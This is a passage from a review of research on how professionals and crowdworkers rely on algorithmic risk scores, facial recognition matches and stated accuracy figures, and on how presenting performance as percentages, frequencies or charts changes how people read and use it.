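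Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. The tool labelled those cases "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those given it by mistake. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed a visit anyway, so the 57% isn't an error rate.

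Investigators' findings suggest that the staff had good reasons. Among families that investigators visited and whose displayed scores were 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

This is probably the best evidence that professionals can correct a tool at work, but it covers a fairly easy kind of error. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, meaning those the model would have calculated from correct inputs, whatever later happened to the child. The staff may not have noticed anything odd about the scores. The fault corrupted the model's inputs but left the records intact, so a screener who read about a family's long history would lean towards an investigation regardless of the score. If the records were misleading, the screener and the model could easily make the same mistake.

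De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these screeners had learned to interpret the records before the tool existed. Screeners who joined later learned the job with a score on the screen and may be less able to work without it.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed workers about how they used this kind of tool. Workers weighed scores against information they had about a family that the model lacked, and formed beliefs about the tool's strengths and weaknesses from everyday use. They also felt pressure from their organisation over how they used it. Comparing scores with one's own expectations is a natural way to test a tool, but it does not show how accurate the tool has been. A surprising score shows that the tool and the worker disagree, and often nobody finds out which was right, especially if the agency closes the case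 without a visit.

### Are professionals different from crowdworkers?

Many experiments on risk scores use online volunteers because professionals are hard to recruit. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2022) gave the same task to both in *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They studied RiskEval, their pseudonym for a tool that prison staff use to estimate the risk of violent reoffending. The participants were 393 crowdworkers and 54 people with relevant training. Of the trained participants, 25 were data scientists or data science students, and 29 were domain experts with a background in fields such as criminology, psychology or social work. Some of the domain experts use RiskEval in their jobs.

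Each participant read 23 facts about each of 11 former prisoners and estimated the risk. Most then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Before seeing it, the trained participants ranked the cases better than the crowdworkers did; their AUC was 0.02 to 0.09 higher. The crowdworkers were slightly more confident, despite being less accurate.

The domain experts also revised 37% of their estimates, the most of any group, compared with 26% for crowdworkers and 13% for data scientists. This counts against the idea that professionals simply dismiss algorithms, though the groups were small and few of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant. Crowdworkers look like a poor substitute for professionals here, but it is hard to tell from these numbers how poor.

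In focus groups afterwards, data scientists said they tended to move halfway towards the algorithm's estimate. Domain experts sometimes did the same but kept their own estimate when they felt sure of it. Some domain experts thought they were working with the RiskEval they knew from their jobs, despite instructions to the contrary. Domain experts regarded a reoffending risk above 30% as high, while some data scientists did not consider even 50% high.

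RiskEval calculates its score from items that staff fill in. Professionals said they sometimes offset a high value on one item with a low value on another until the final score matched what they thought appropriate. In the records, such a case would look like perfect reliance on the tool, even though the professional had decided first and adjusted the score to fit. The tool therefore could not correct a mistake in the professional's judgment.

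### Can people spot a false face match?

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch a facial recognition algorithm's false matches. They collected pairs of photographs of different people that four commercial algorithms would accept as the same person. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing different people and three showing the same person.

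The researchers sorted the false matches by the strictest threshold they could pass. The easiest passed at a false match rate of one in 1,000 but not at one in 10,000, and the hardest passed at one in 100,000 but not at one in a million. Volunteers accepted 8.5% of the easiest false matches and 21% of the hardest. They weren't especially inclined to accept matches, since they also failed to accept a third of the true ones.

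A strict threshold is still worth having. Lowering the false match rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 removes 99% of false matches, which easily outweighs reviewers' worse performance on those that remain. But a police force can't work out its overall error rate by multiplying the algorithm's false match rate by the average share of false matches that reviewers miss, because the faces that a strict algorithm wrongly matches are also the ones people are most likely to confuse.

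Among the hardest pairs, volunteers missed nearly twice as many false matches from one algorithm as from another, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. A buyer who compared only the algorithms' error rates would not have seen this difference.

The volunteers had sharp photographs, no time limit and only one pair to consider at a time, and nobody told them what the algorithm had decided. Police often work with worse images and longer lists, and they know that the software picked the candidates. Some police have training, but the studies of professional examiners that Argueta and colleagues summarise are not especially reassuring. In a study by White and colleagues, professionals were correct about 70% of the time when they compared a photograph with the eight most similar passport photographs from a database of over a million. Heyer and colleagues found that Australian government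 examiners raised more false alarms and found fewer true matches when the candidate list was longer. Clothier and colleagues found that newer, more accurate software made the examiner's task harder because it returned more convincing lookalikes.

### From a match to an arrest

The lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its finding on database size, shows how weak a check a witness can be on the software's candidate. The participants were 104 university students, who spent a few minutes getting to know a face, took a short break, and then viewed six photographs one at a time. In most lineups a lookalike from the search replaced the person they had studied, alongside five "fillers", or photographs of other people who would be known to be innocent in a real investigation. The right answer was to pick nobody:

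| Size of collection searched | Picked the lookalike | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| About 24,000 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

Participants picked lookalikes from the two smaller collections about as often as the average filler, which they picked about 6% or 7% of the time. They picked the lookalike from the largest collection more than twice as often as the average filler.

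These results also give a rough likelihood ratio for a witness's choice. When the person they had studied was in the lineup, participants picked that person 55% of the time. They were therefore nearly seven times as likely to pick a suspect who was the culprit as one who was a lookalike from the smallest collection. For the largest collection, the ratio fell to under three, not much higher than the ratio for a flag from the risk assessment tool in the worked example. The exact values aren't very reliable, because the experiment used only eight target faces and not quite the same set for every collection size. But real police databases are far larger than 24,000 photographs, and the ratio could well be lower there.

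Argueta and colleagues name nine people whom police wrongly arrested after a witness picked them from a lineup built around a match. In many of the known cases, the witness's choice appears to have been the only evidence besides the match itself, even though the police may have called the match a lead.

The arrest of Porcha Woodruff shows that police can have many chances to notice a mistake. A search with an image from surveillance video returned an old booking photograph of Woodruff. Although a newer driver's licence photograph of her existed, police put an old one in the lineup, and the victim picked it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy. The case was dismissed.

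Such cases cannot show how often officers accept a wrong candidate. They become public because every check failed, and there is no comparable list of wrong candidates whom officers rejected.

### Why staff catch some errors and miss others

The call screeners had evidence that did not depend on the tool. They had heard the allegation and could read the records, so they could still reach a sound decision when the score was wrong. Someone who reviews a face match, like a witness at a lineup, has little to go on except the resemblance that misled the software. An alibi or an obvious physical difference would be a much better check.

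Extra time probably helps only if decision-makers have something to look up. De-Arteaga and colleagues think having time to inspect the records helped screeners, and they cite research in which time pressure increased over-reliance. The volunteers who compared faces had as long as they liked and still accepted a fifth of the hardest false matches. Heyer and colleagues found that examiners' faster judgements were more accurate, perhaps because the easy comparisons took less time.

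The effect of accountability depends on which decision staff have to justify. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to ignore a very high score but not to follow one, and staff still closed a third of those cases. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 instead requires police to justify acting on a match. If they use facial recognition to identify a suspect, they may not hold a lineup unless other evidence supports the suspicion. Argueta and colleagues argue that a rule like this might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests, since it makes investigators look for evidence that the software did not supply. None of the studies here compared different accountability rules, so how much they change staff behaviour is unknown.

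Decision-makers also catch an error more easily when it looks wrong to them. Participants in the RiskEval focus groups said they hurried through the first few cases but slowed down when the algorithm's estimate was far from their own. The Dutch officers likewise trusted advice less when it went against their judgement. An officer has no such cue with a false match from a large database, because the candidate looks like the person in the photograph.

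## Does a stated accuracy figure change how far people rely on a tool?

In experiments with online volunteers, which provide most of the evidence, a high accuracy figure usually makes people follow a tool more, but the effect is modest and shrinks once they have seen how the tool performs. Judges, police officers and caseworkers seldom see an accuracy figure when they use a tool.

### Predicting second dates

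Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 US crowdworkers to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants read about the two people, including how one had rated the other on qualities such as sincerity, and predicted whether the rater would want a second date. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

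Some participants read that the model had been right about 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of people in an earlier test, and a reminder appeared with every prediction. Others saw no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, so differences between the groups had to come from the figure. (The figures were true. The researchers had built four models with those accuracies and chosen dates on which all four gave the same answer.)

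The researchers measured reliance in two ways. The agreement fraction is the share of all tasks in which a participant's final answer matched the model's, including those in which they would have agreed anyway. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed to the model's answer. Neither fraction measures appropriate reliance, since switching to a wrong answer counts as much as switching to a right one.

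In the first 20 tasks, participants who saw a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% followed the model more than those who saw 60%, 70% or no figure. There was little detectable difference within either group. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation between participants in how often they switched.

Participants then learned how accurate they and the model had been so far. The model's accuracy was 80% for everyone. In the remaining 20 tasks, stated accuracy accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in switching, and there was no longer a detectable difference in behavior between people who had seen 70% and those who had seen 95%. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no significant difference at any stage, though this is weak evidence about decisions with serious consequences.

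Two follow-up experiments, with 757 and 1,042 crowdworkers, varied the accuracy that participants observed. When the model had been right every time, a stated accuracy of 90% still produced more reliance than 60%. When it had been right only 55% of the time, the difference disappeared. When the stated accuracies were further apart, at 50% and 90%, they affected reliance even after participants had observed 55% accuracy. Observed accuracy affected reliance regardless of the stated figure.

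Yin and colleagues also looked at whose trust rose after the feedback. The explanation that best fit their data was that people compared the model's observed accuracy with their own and trusted it more if it had done better, unless it fell well short of its stated accuracy. This exploratory analysis suggests that a developer who overstates a tool's accuracy could lose trust the tool would otherwise have earned.

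### Does the size of the number matter?

Another early experiment found that people responded to being shown an accuracy figure, but its size made little difference. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People do about as well as chance at this, while the researchers' classifier was right 87% of the time. Showing participants the classifier's answers raised their accuracy by about 21% relative to working alone, and adding the 87% figure raised the gain to about 46%. If they started at about 50%, those gains would mean roughly 60% and 73% correct, still below the 87% they would have reached by accepting every answer.

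When Lai and Tan then varied the stated accuracy, participants were not sensitive to the change, and even a figure that implied poor performance made them more likely to follow the classifier than no figure did. Perhaps any figure makes a tool look properly tested. In the speed-dating study, by contrast, a stated accuracy of 60% produced about as much reliance as no figure. The participants who judged reviews may have been more willing to accept any help, since people have almost no intuition about fake reviews but some about romance, though neither study tested this.

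Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, measured what people expect when they have no accuracy figure, which both earlier studies had left out. They gave 545 US participants five transcripts from a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Participants guessed which one, then saw an AI's guesses and could keep their own or switch. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and told about half the participants how many it had got right.

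| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI, no figure | Switched to the AI, figure given | Change in own accuracy, no figure | Change in own accuracy, figure given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | about 0 |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

(The switching rates here are shares of all transcripts, so they are not comparable with the switch fractions in the speed-dating study. The two-point changes were not statistically significant.)

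When given no accuracy figure, participants expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. A stated accuracy of 60% therefore matched their expectations and changed reliance little, while figures of 20% and 40% were lower than they expected and reduced it. If this holds more widely, the same figure could raise reliance among people who expect little of a tool and lower it among people who think the tool is nearly infallible.

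Participants also overestimated their own ability when comparing themselves with the AI. Their average confidence in their guesses was about 60%, but only about 35% of the guesses were right. They may have understood the AI's accuracy figure correctly but seen little to gain from relying on the best AI, which was right 60% of the time. Accepting all of its guesses would have given them 60% accuracy, but they finished with 46% to 48%.

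*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Participants used AI recommendations to help them judge from photographs how likely people were to be over 21. Those who believed the AI was more accurate gave it more weight, and those who were more confident in their own judgement gave it less. Believing the AI to be 30 percentage points more accurate was associated with about 0.1 more weight on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a correlation, so it does not show that raising someone's belief in the AI's accuracy would lead them to give it more weight.

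These results make it hard to say that people are generally for or against algorithms. Irlenbusch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments since 2020. People may underuse good systems and over-rely on deficient ones.

### Is 90% worth 90%?

People may also distort the number itself, as they do with the odds in a gamble. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight *w* that people give to a stated probability *p*:

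*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

The curvature γ determines how much people distort probabilities. When γ is 1, they weight every probability at its actual value. When γ is somewhat below 1, they overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gambles involving gains.

People who read accuracy figures as they read gambling odds would treat a stated accuracy of 90% as about 71%. In this case, *p* is 0.9. Raising 0.9 to the power 0.61 gives 0.938, and raising 0.1 to the same power gives 0.245. Their sum is 1.183, which gives 1.318 when raised to the power 1/0.61. Dividing 0.938 by 1.318 gives 0.71. The same calculation turns 20% into 26%.

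The formula also suggests that wording could affect how people judge a tool. If a tool is described as "80% correct", the formula predicts that people would treat the 80% as 61%. If the same tool is described as "20% incorrect" and the formula applies to the error rate, they would treat the 20% as 26%, which leaves 74% for correct answers. The tool would therefore look better when described by its errors. But the word "incorrect" might well put people off and have the opposite effect, so an agency would have to try both wordings on its own staff.

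These numbers are a poor basis for predicting what a court will do. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate came from people weighing probabilities against sums of money in choices between gambles, not from people reading accuracy figures. A judge using a risk score has the facts of a case and a duty to the defendant to consider as well as the score.

### What people learn by watching a tool

Experience with the tool weakened the effect of the stated figure in the speed-dating study, but the researchers counted how often the tool was right and showed participants the result. People who have to judge a tool's accuracy for themselves can do it badly.

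In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 crowdworkers estimated the chance that each of 25 real defendants would be rearrested or miss court if released. Some also saw the estimate from a risk assessment tool with an AUC of 0.67, similar to tools that courts use. Green and Chen scored each prediction by subtracting the squared error from 1, so a prediction of 50% always earned 0.75.

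| | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the tool's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People predicted better with the tool than without it, but when they adjusted its predictions, they made them worse. Without the tool, they scored barely better than someone who answered 50% every time. About 30% of defendants in the larger set of cases from which the sample was drawn broke the terms of their release. If the sample was similar, answering 30% for everyone would have scored about 0.79, roughly the same as people scored with the tool's help.

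Participants who were more confident had slightly lower scores. Their ratings of the tool's accuracy had no significant relationship with how well it had done on the defendants they saw. This is weak evidence of poor judgement, because everyone used the same tool, so its performance varied only with the draw of 25 defendants, and nobody can tell a good prediction from a bad one without knowing what the defendant did next. Participants could tell roughly how much the tool had influenced them.

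Participants in the study used the tool differently for Black and white defendants, which an overall accuracy figure does not reveal. When the tool's estimate was higher than people's unaided predictions, it pulled their predictions up 26% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants also went above the tool's estimate in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Much of this second difference seems to arise because participants counted arrests and convictions that the tool had already taken into account.

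People are better at matching their reliance to a tool's accuracy when they see results at once. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) had over 400 crowdworkers play an online game about drilling for oil. Players chose 25 spots on each of three maps and learned the yield after every choice. Those with a more accurate system followed its suggestions more closely, and the researchers saw neither algorithm aversion nor automation bias. In a survey afterwards, however, players' acceptance of the system depended much less on its accuracy. A survey of staff could therefore miss changes in how much they rely on a tool.

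Quick feedback does not guarantee an accurate impression, though. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, kept a system's accuracy at 80% through three rounds and asked people to estimate it after each one. When 107 crowdworkers checked software that located faces in photographs, their estimates fell between the first round and the last. The estimates rose when 144 other crowdworkers checked software that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks, and rose again in a repeat with 94 students. The analysis included only people who had shown they could recognise most of the errors.

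Honeycutt and colleagues tested whether correcting a system lowers people's opinion of it, with mixed results. In the face experiment, participants who redrew incorrect boxes were more likely to say the system had got worse than those who only marked answers right or wrong. But, contrary to the paper's summary, the two groups did not differ significantly in their accuracy estimates or their trust. In the text experiments, giving feedback made no difference to either measure. The researchers suggest the results differed because redrawing a box fixes an obvious mistake, whereas choosing a passage's most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this explanation remains a guess.

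People also judge some errors more harshly than others. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) asked people in Dresden to rate a simulated AI's performance from 0 to 100. The AI had marked the people it detected in images from railway tracks. In an experiment with 33 participants, they gave flawless detection an average of 95, a false alarm 79 and a miss 65.

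Most of that gap came from how dangerous the miss was. Participants rated a miss at 38 when the person was on the tracks close to the train, and at 80, about the same as a false alarm, when the person was far away and off the tracks. Yet an instruction video had explained that the AI could not assess danger and only had to find people. Participants were partly rating the harm an error could do, which makes sense when choosing a safety system but gives a poor estimate of accuracy. Errors also lowered ratings more when participants judged a sequence as a whole. Sequences with a miss averaged 65 when judged this way, compared with 76 when participants rated the ten images one by one.

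Both problems may be worse in court, because a judge may well hear about a released defendant's serious crime but cannot learn which detained defendants would have stayed out of trouble. Judges are therefore likely to learn of many of a risk tool's alarming misses and almost none of its false positives. None of these experiments tested judges, but experience on the bench is unlikely to give an accurate impression of a tool's error rates.

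### When is it right to discount a figure?

Users can reasonably discount an accuracy figure when the test may not describe their own cases. For example, a police force that searches blurred images at a different match threshold has good reason to doubt a laboratory result. Users should weigh their own experience according to how much of it they have. In the speed-dating study, each accuracy figure came from a test on 500 people, while participants saw only 20 results before the feedback. A model with a stated accuracy of 90% had made correct predictions for 450 of the 500. If it then gets 16 of 20 right, its combined record is 466 out of 520, or 89.6%. Someone who thinks the new cases resemble the test cases should therefore barely change their estimate of the model's accuracy.

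A model that was really 90% accurate would get 11 (55%) or fewer of 20 cases right less than once in 10,000 attempts, so it is sensible to conclude from such a result that the test does not apply to these cases. Participants in the speed-dating study were therefore right to rely less on the stated figure after seeing 55% accuracy. How much less they relied on it after seeing 80% is harder to defend, though they knew only that the test had used "a large data set".

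A person who treats 90% as less than 90% may also be reasoning well. Suppose someone expects most tools to be about 60% accurate and holds that belief as firmly as if they had watched 20 cases, 12 of them correct. If a tool then gets 18 out of 20 right in a test, they should estimate its accuracy at 30 out of 40, or 75%. They would similarly adjust a very low figure upwards. These adjustments look just like the distortion that Tversky and Kahneman's formula describes, but a sound adjustment shrinks as the test gets bigger. If the tool got 450 out of 500 right, the same person should estimate 89%. The formula does not include the size of the test, so an experiment that varied the size could help distinguish sound reasoning from distortion.

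In the game-show experiment, participants had no reason to doubt that the accuracy figure applied to their task, because it described the same five transcripts they had read. If the AI was right on one of the five, its choice had a 20% chance of being correct on average, and each of the other two contestants had a 40% chance. Yet participants who knew the AI was right on only one switched to its guess in 14% of transcripts. Unless something in the transcript favored the AI's choice, switching was a mistake.

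Much of the resistance to the best AI was also unwarranted. Someone who cut its accuracy figure by a quarter, from 60% to 45%, should still have preferred its guesses to their own, which were right 37% of the time on those transcripts. Doubts about a test justify overriding a tool only if the person's own judgement is likely to be better. Officials rarely have an accuracy figure for their own judgement, and most of the bail judges whose overrides Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm.

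## Does the form in which performance is shown change how it is read?

Clearer presentation helps people answer questions about a tool's performance, but it doesn't reliably lead them to use the tool better. Studies often don't separate understanding a figure, trusting the tool and making good decisions with it, although one can change without the others. Most of the evidence again comes from online volunteers. The main exceptions are older experiments on doctors and forensic clinicians, who read medical statistics and estimates of violence risk rather than a tool's test results.

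### One tool, four presentations

An agency could describe the tool from the 1,000-defendant example in percentages: 20% of defendants reoffend, and the tool flags 70% of those who will and 30% of those who won't. This makes it easy to read off the error rates and compare them with a rival tool's. It is much harder to see how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend, because the reader has to weight each rate by the size of the group it applies to:

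(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 = 37%

Natural frequencies are counts that start from one group of people and split it step by step. For example, of 1,000 defendants, 200 will reoffend, and the tool flags 140 of them. Of the 800 who won't, it flags 240. To find the chance that a flagged defendant will reoffend, the reader only has to divide 140 by the 380 flagged in total, because the counts already reflect the size of each group. "30 out of every 100 people who don't reoffend" also uses whole numbers, but it leaves the reader with the same work as "30%" because it doesn't show how large that group is.

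The confusion matrix also gives the totals, so a reader can calculate any of these rates from it. Choosing whether to divide by the row total or the column total is hard.

A flow chart guides that choice by putting one split before the other:

- 1,000 defendants → 380 flagged as high risk → 140 reoffend, 240 do not
- 1,000 defendants → 620 rated low risk → 60 reoffend, 560 do not

A judge with a flagged defendant can see from the top line that 140 of the 380 people flagged reoffend. The false positive rate is harder to find, because the 800 people who don't reoffend are split between the two lines. A chart that first divided people by outcome would make the false positive rate easier to find and the reoffending rate among flagged people harder, so the designer has to know which question the reader will ask.

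### Do people get the number right?

In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argue that nobody can judge how well people combine base rates with new evidence without considering the form in which they receive the information. Earlier research had suggested that people are simply bad at it, but the same calculation takes fewer steps with natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians' answers improved on all four diagnostic tasks when the information was given as frequencies, though only 46% were correct. A risk flag has the same structure as a positive medical test, so frequencies would probably help judges too, but many would probably still get the answer wrong.

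Confusion matrices are hard to read for people who have never seen one. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2020), seven students and 102 crowdworkers tried to read a standard matrix of results from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Nearly all had trouble with terms such as "false positive". One asked whether "positive" meant that the tool had rated someone high risk or that the person had reoffended. About half of the crowdworkers also couldn't tell which direction to read the table in. *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors (extended version)* (2018) reports a similar problem among users at three levels of expertise, who confused what the software predicted with what was true.

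Shen and colleagues then showed each of 483 other crowdworkers one of five presentations and asked them 11 questions about the results for two groups of defendants. Four of the presentations replaced the technical terms with plain labels such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended".

| Presentation | Correct answers out of 11 | Rated easy to understand (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 6.7 | 2.9 |
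| Matrix with plain labels | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Tree diagram with plain labels | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.9 | 4.8 |

Plain labels on the matrix brought the largest gain and cost nothing. Of the three charts, only the flow chart did significantly better overall than the relabelled matrix. Its users didn't find it any easier, perhaps because the design was unfamiliar. An agency that asked staff which format they preferred could therefore miss the one they read most accurately.

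Plain labels helped least on the set of four questions where a judge would most need help, and did not significantly improve scores there. The flow chart raised scores on this set by a further 0.3 of a question. Two of the questions were about rates that are easy to confuse: the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rated high risk, and the share of high-risk defendants who did not reoffend. The other two were only about which group had more people in a given cell, so it is unclear from the scores how many participants still confused the rates.

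### Can a clearer number also be more alarming?

Stating a risk as a frequency rather than a percentage can change how people react to it, even when no calculation is needed. In *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) studied how forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judge whether a patient is dangerous. These clinicians saw a risk of "2 out of 10" as much higher than one of "20%". According to a follow-up article, *Communicating Violence Risk*, clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely".

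Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the more frightening images that frequencies evoke. "20 out of 100 patients" may make a reader picture 20 violent people, whereas "20% likely" describes one patient who probably won't harm anyone.

This is compatible with the findings on physicians. The physicians had to combine several numbers, and the frequency format helped them reach a demonstrably correct answer. The clinicians already had the final estimate, so their stronger reaction did not reflect better understanding. It is also unclear which wording led to better decisions about patients, since a clinician might take a 20% risk too lightly or too seriously.

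The wording could matter in court, though. Replacing "37%" with "37 of every 100 flagged defendants reoffend" might make the figure clearer but also lead judges to detain more people. Adding that the other 63 do not reoffend might balance the image of 37 people reoffending. An agency might similarly test how people respond to "correct" and "incorrect" when it reports accuracy.

### Does understanding a figure change reliance?

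People may underuse an accurate tool because they don't understand what its accuracy figure means. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested this with 281 crowdworkers, who approved or rejected ten loan applications, each listing 12 facts such as income and credit history. Participants made a decision, saw a system's advice and could then change their minds.

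One group saw only the system's advice. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure with an analogy that likened the system's reliability to that of a five-day weather forecast or the AstraZeneca covid vaccine, or to the punctuality of French trains. The system was right about seven of the ten loans.

Showing participants an accuracy figure or an analogy did not significantly change how often they agreed with the system or switched to its advice, or how much they said they trusted it. They made the right final decision 54% of the time with advice alone, 55% with the accuracy figure and 48% with an analogy. They would have been right 70% of the time if they had always accepted the advice.

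The 75% figure had no effect, which fits the first speed-dating experiment, where only the 90% and 95% figures increased reliance.

Numeracy made no significant difference to reliance, with or without an analogy. However, He and colleagues asked participants to rate their own ease with numbers, and the average rating was 4.5 out of 6, so this is a weak test of whether explanations help people who struggle with percentages. A general tendency to trust automated systems did predict reliance. Participants who scored higher on it were more likely to agree with the advice and to switch to it, although both correlations were modest, at about 0.27.

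The analogies did affect how people felt. Participants rated the weather analogy 3.7 out of 5 for usefulness and the train analogy 2.4. Those who knew more about what the system was compared to felt they understood the system better, but they did not rely on it more. Of the 57 people who commented unfavourably on the analogies, 14 said the percentage was clear enough by itself. Another participant thought weather forecasts were wrong most of the time and thought the same of the system. An analogy can thus lead people to judge a tool by their opinion of something unrelated.

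The reason accuracy fell is less clear. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies made people more aware that the system could be wrong, so they preferred their own answers. But this should have reduced reliance, which did not fall significantly. Participants may have followed about as much advice but at worse moments, or the group may have started with worse answers.

In a follow-up experiment, 248 people each saw all three analogies, and their reliance did not differ significantly across the analogies. Since everyone saw an analogy, the experiment could not show whether a plain percentage would have been better.

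He and colleagues think that participants relied too little on the system because they overestimated their own ability. This is plausible, since 20 people in a pilot study got only 43% of the decisions right without advice, but the researchers inferred the overconfidence rather than measuring it. In *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, a dissertation that includes the loan study and several later ones, He (2025) concludes that misjudging one's own competence can cause under-reliance and misjudging the AI's competence can cause over-reliance.

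Under-reliance explains only some of the participants' errors on the loans. About half came from agreeing with the system when it was wrong. Since participants made about 4.8 errors each and the system made three, they must have ended up agreeing with nearly 80% of its wrong outputs, but only about 65% of its right ones. This is probably because people who often choose the wrong answer unaided will often start out sharing the system's mistakes, not because they were drawn to bad advice. Understanding the 75% figure perfectly would not have helped them avoid these errors, because it does not identify which outputs are wrong.

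### Does a confidence score help?

Some tools attach a confidence score to each output, which estimates the chance that that output is right. In principle, this is closer to what a user needs than an overall accuracy figure. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested the two together with 1,224 US crowdworkers, using the speed-dating task again. They varied whether the model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, whether it got 55% or 95% of the first 20 dates right, and whether its confidence scores were all between 50% and 80% or all between 80% and 100%.

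After the first 20 dates, participants learned how accurate the model had been. All of them then saw the same predictions for another 20. The table gives the effects on those later tasks in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large:

| Change in the model | Belief that its predictions were right | Switching to its predictions | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence scores | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
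| Higher stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Higher observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Higher confidence scores made people think the predictions more likely to be right, but didn't make them follow the predictions more. Rechkemmer and Yin offer two explanations. People may follow a prediction only when their belief in it passes some threshold, so an increase that falls short of the threshold doesn't change what they do. Or they may have used the confidence score as an anchor, since they had just read it and had to state their belief on the same scale. In that case, the experiment overstates how much the scores changed what people actually believed.

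The design also does not test whether people can use confidence scores to pick out a model's doubtful predictions, which is the most useful thing the scores could do. Each participant saw either only high scores or only low ones, so the comparison shows only whether people follow a more confident model more often. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people switched more often to predictions with high confidence scores. Switching in this way would improve decisions only if the scores were well calibrated.

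### Does it matter how people see the prediction?

Changing how people receive a tool's predictions can improve their decisions, even when they see no figure on its performance. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen had 1,156 crowdworkers estimate risks for 40 criminal defendants each, and 732 do the same for 40 loan applicants each. Answering 50% every time would score 0.75, as in their earlier experiment.

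| What participants saw | Score for defendants | Score for loans |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The tool's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The tool's prediction, after making their own | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The tool's prediction, then the real outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| (The tool alone) | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Two other versions were tested. One filled in the tool's prediction as the default answer, and the other explained which facts had influenced the prediction. Neither differed significantly from showing the prediction alone.

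Having people make their own prediction before seeing the tool's worked best and also reduced racial disparity. When people simply saw the tool's prediction, their average adjustments for Black and white defendants differed by 2.3 percentage points, with higher risk estimates for Black defendants. The gap shrank to 0.6 points when they predicted first.

Showing people the real outcome after each prediction made their predictions worse, probably because each outcome was all-or-nothing. A defendant either breaks the terms of release or doesn't, and after seeing the first result many participants began to answer as if the risk must be close to 0% or 100%. In predictions about defendants, the feedback cancelled nearly all of the benefit of having the tool.

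People could not reliably judge the tool's accuracy in any of the versions. Among those who made their own predictions first, people who saw the tool perform better rated it slightly less accurate. So a procedure can improve decisions on average while leaving people unable to tell how good the tool is. The gains were also small, and a judge with a few minutes per case might treat the initial prediction as a formality.

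### What does a simple figure hide?

A judge with a flagged defendant would find it easiest to use the fact that 37 of every 100 people the tool flags reoffend. But this figure leaves out the 60 reoffenders the tool missed, and it depends on the base rate. The two error rates are harder to use but could stay the same from court to court. A simple frequency therefore needs the local base rate beside it, and somebody has to update the frequency when the base rate changes.

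An overall figure also hides differences between groups, but separate figures for each group need not overwhelm lay readers. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the crowdworkers who used flow charts had to compare two groups and still answered about 80% of the questions correctly. Shen and colleagues caution, though, that even a clear matrix does not describe the data behind a test or the tool's effects in real use.

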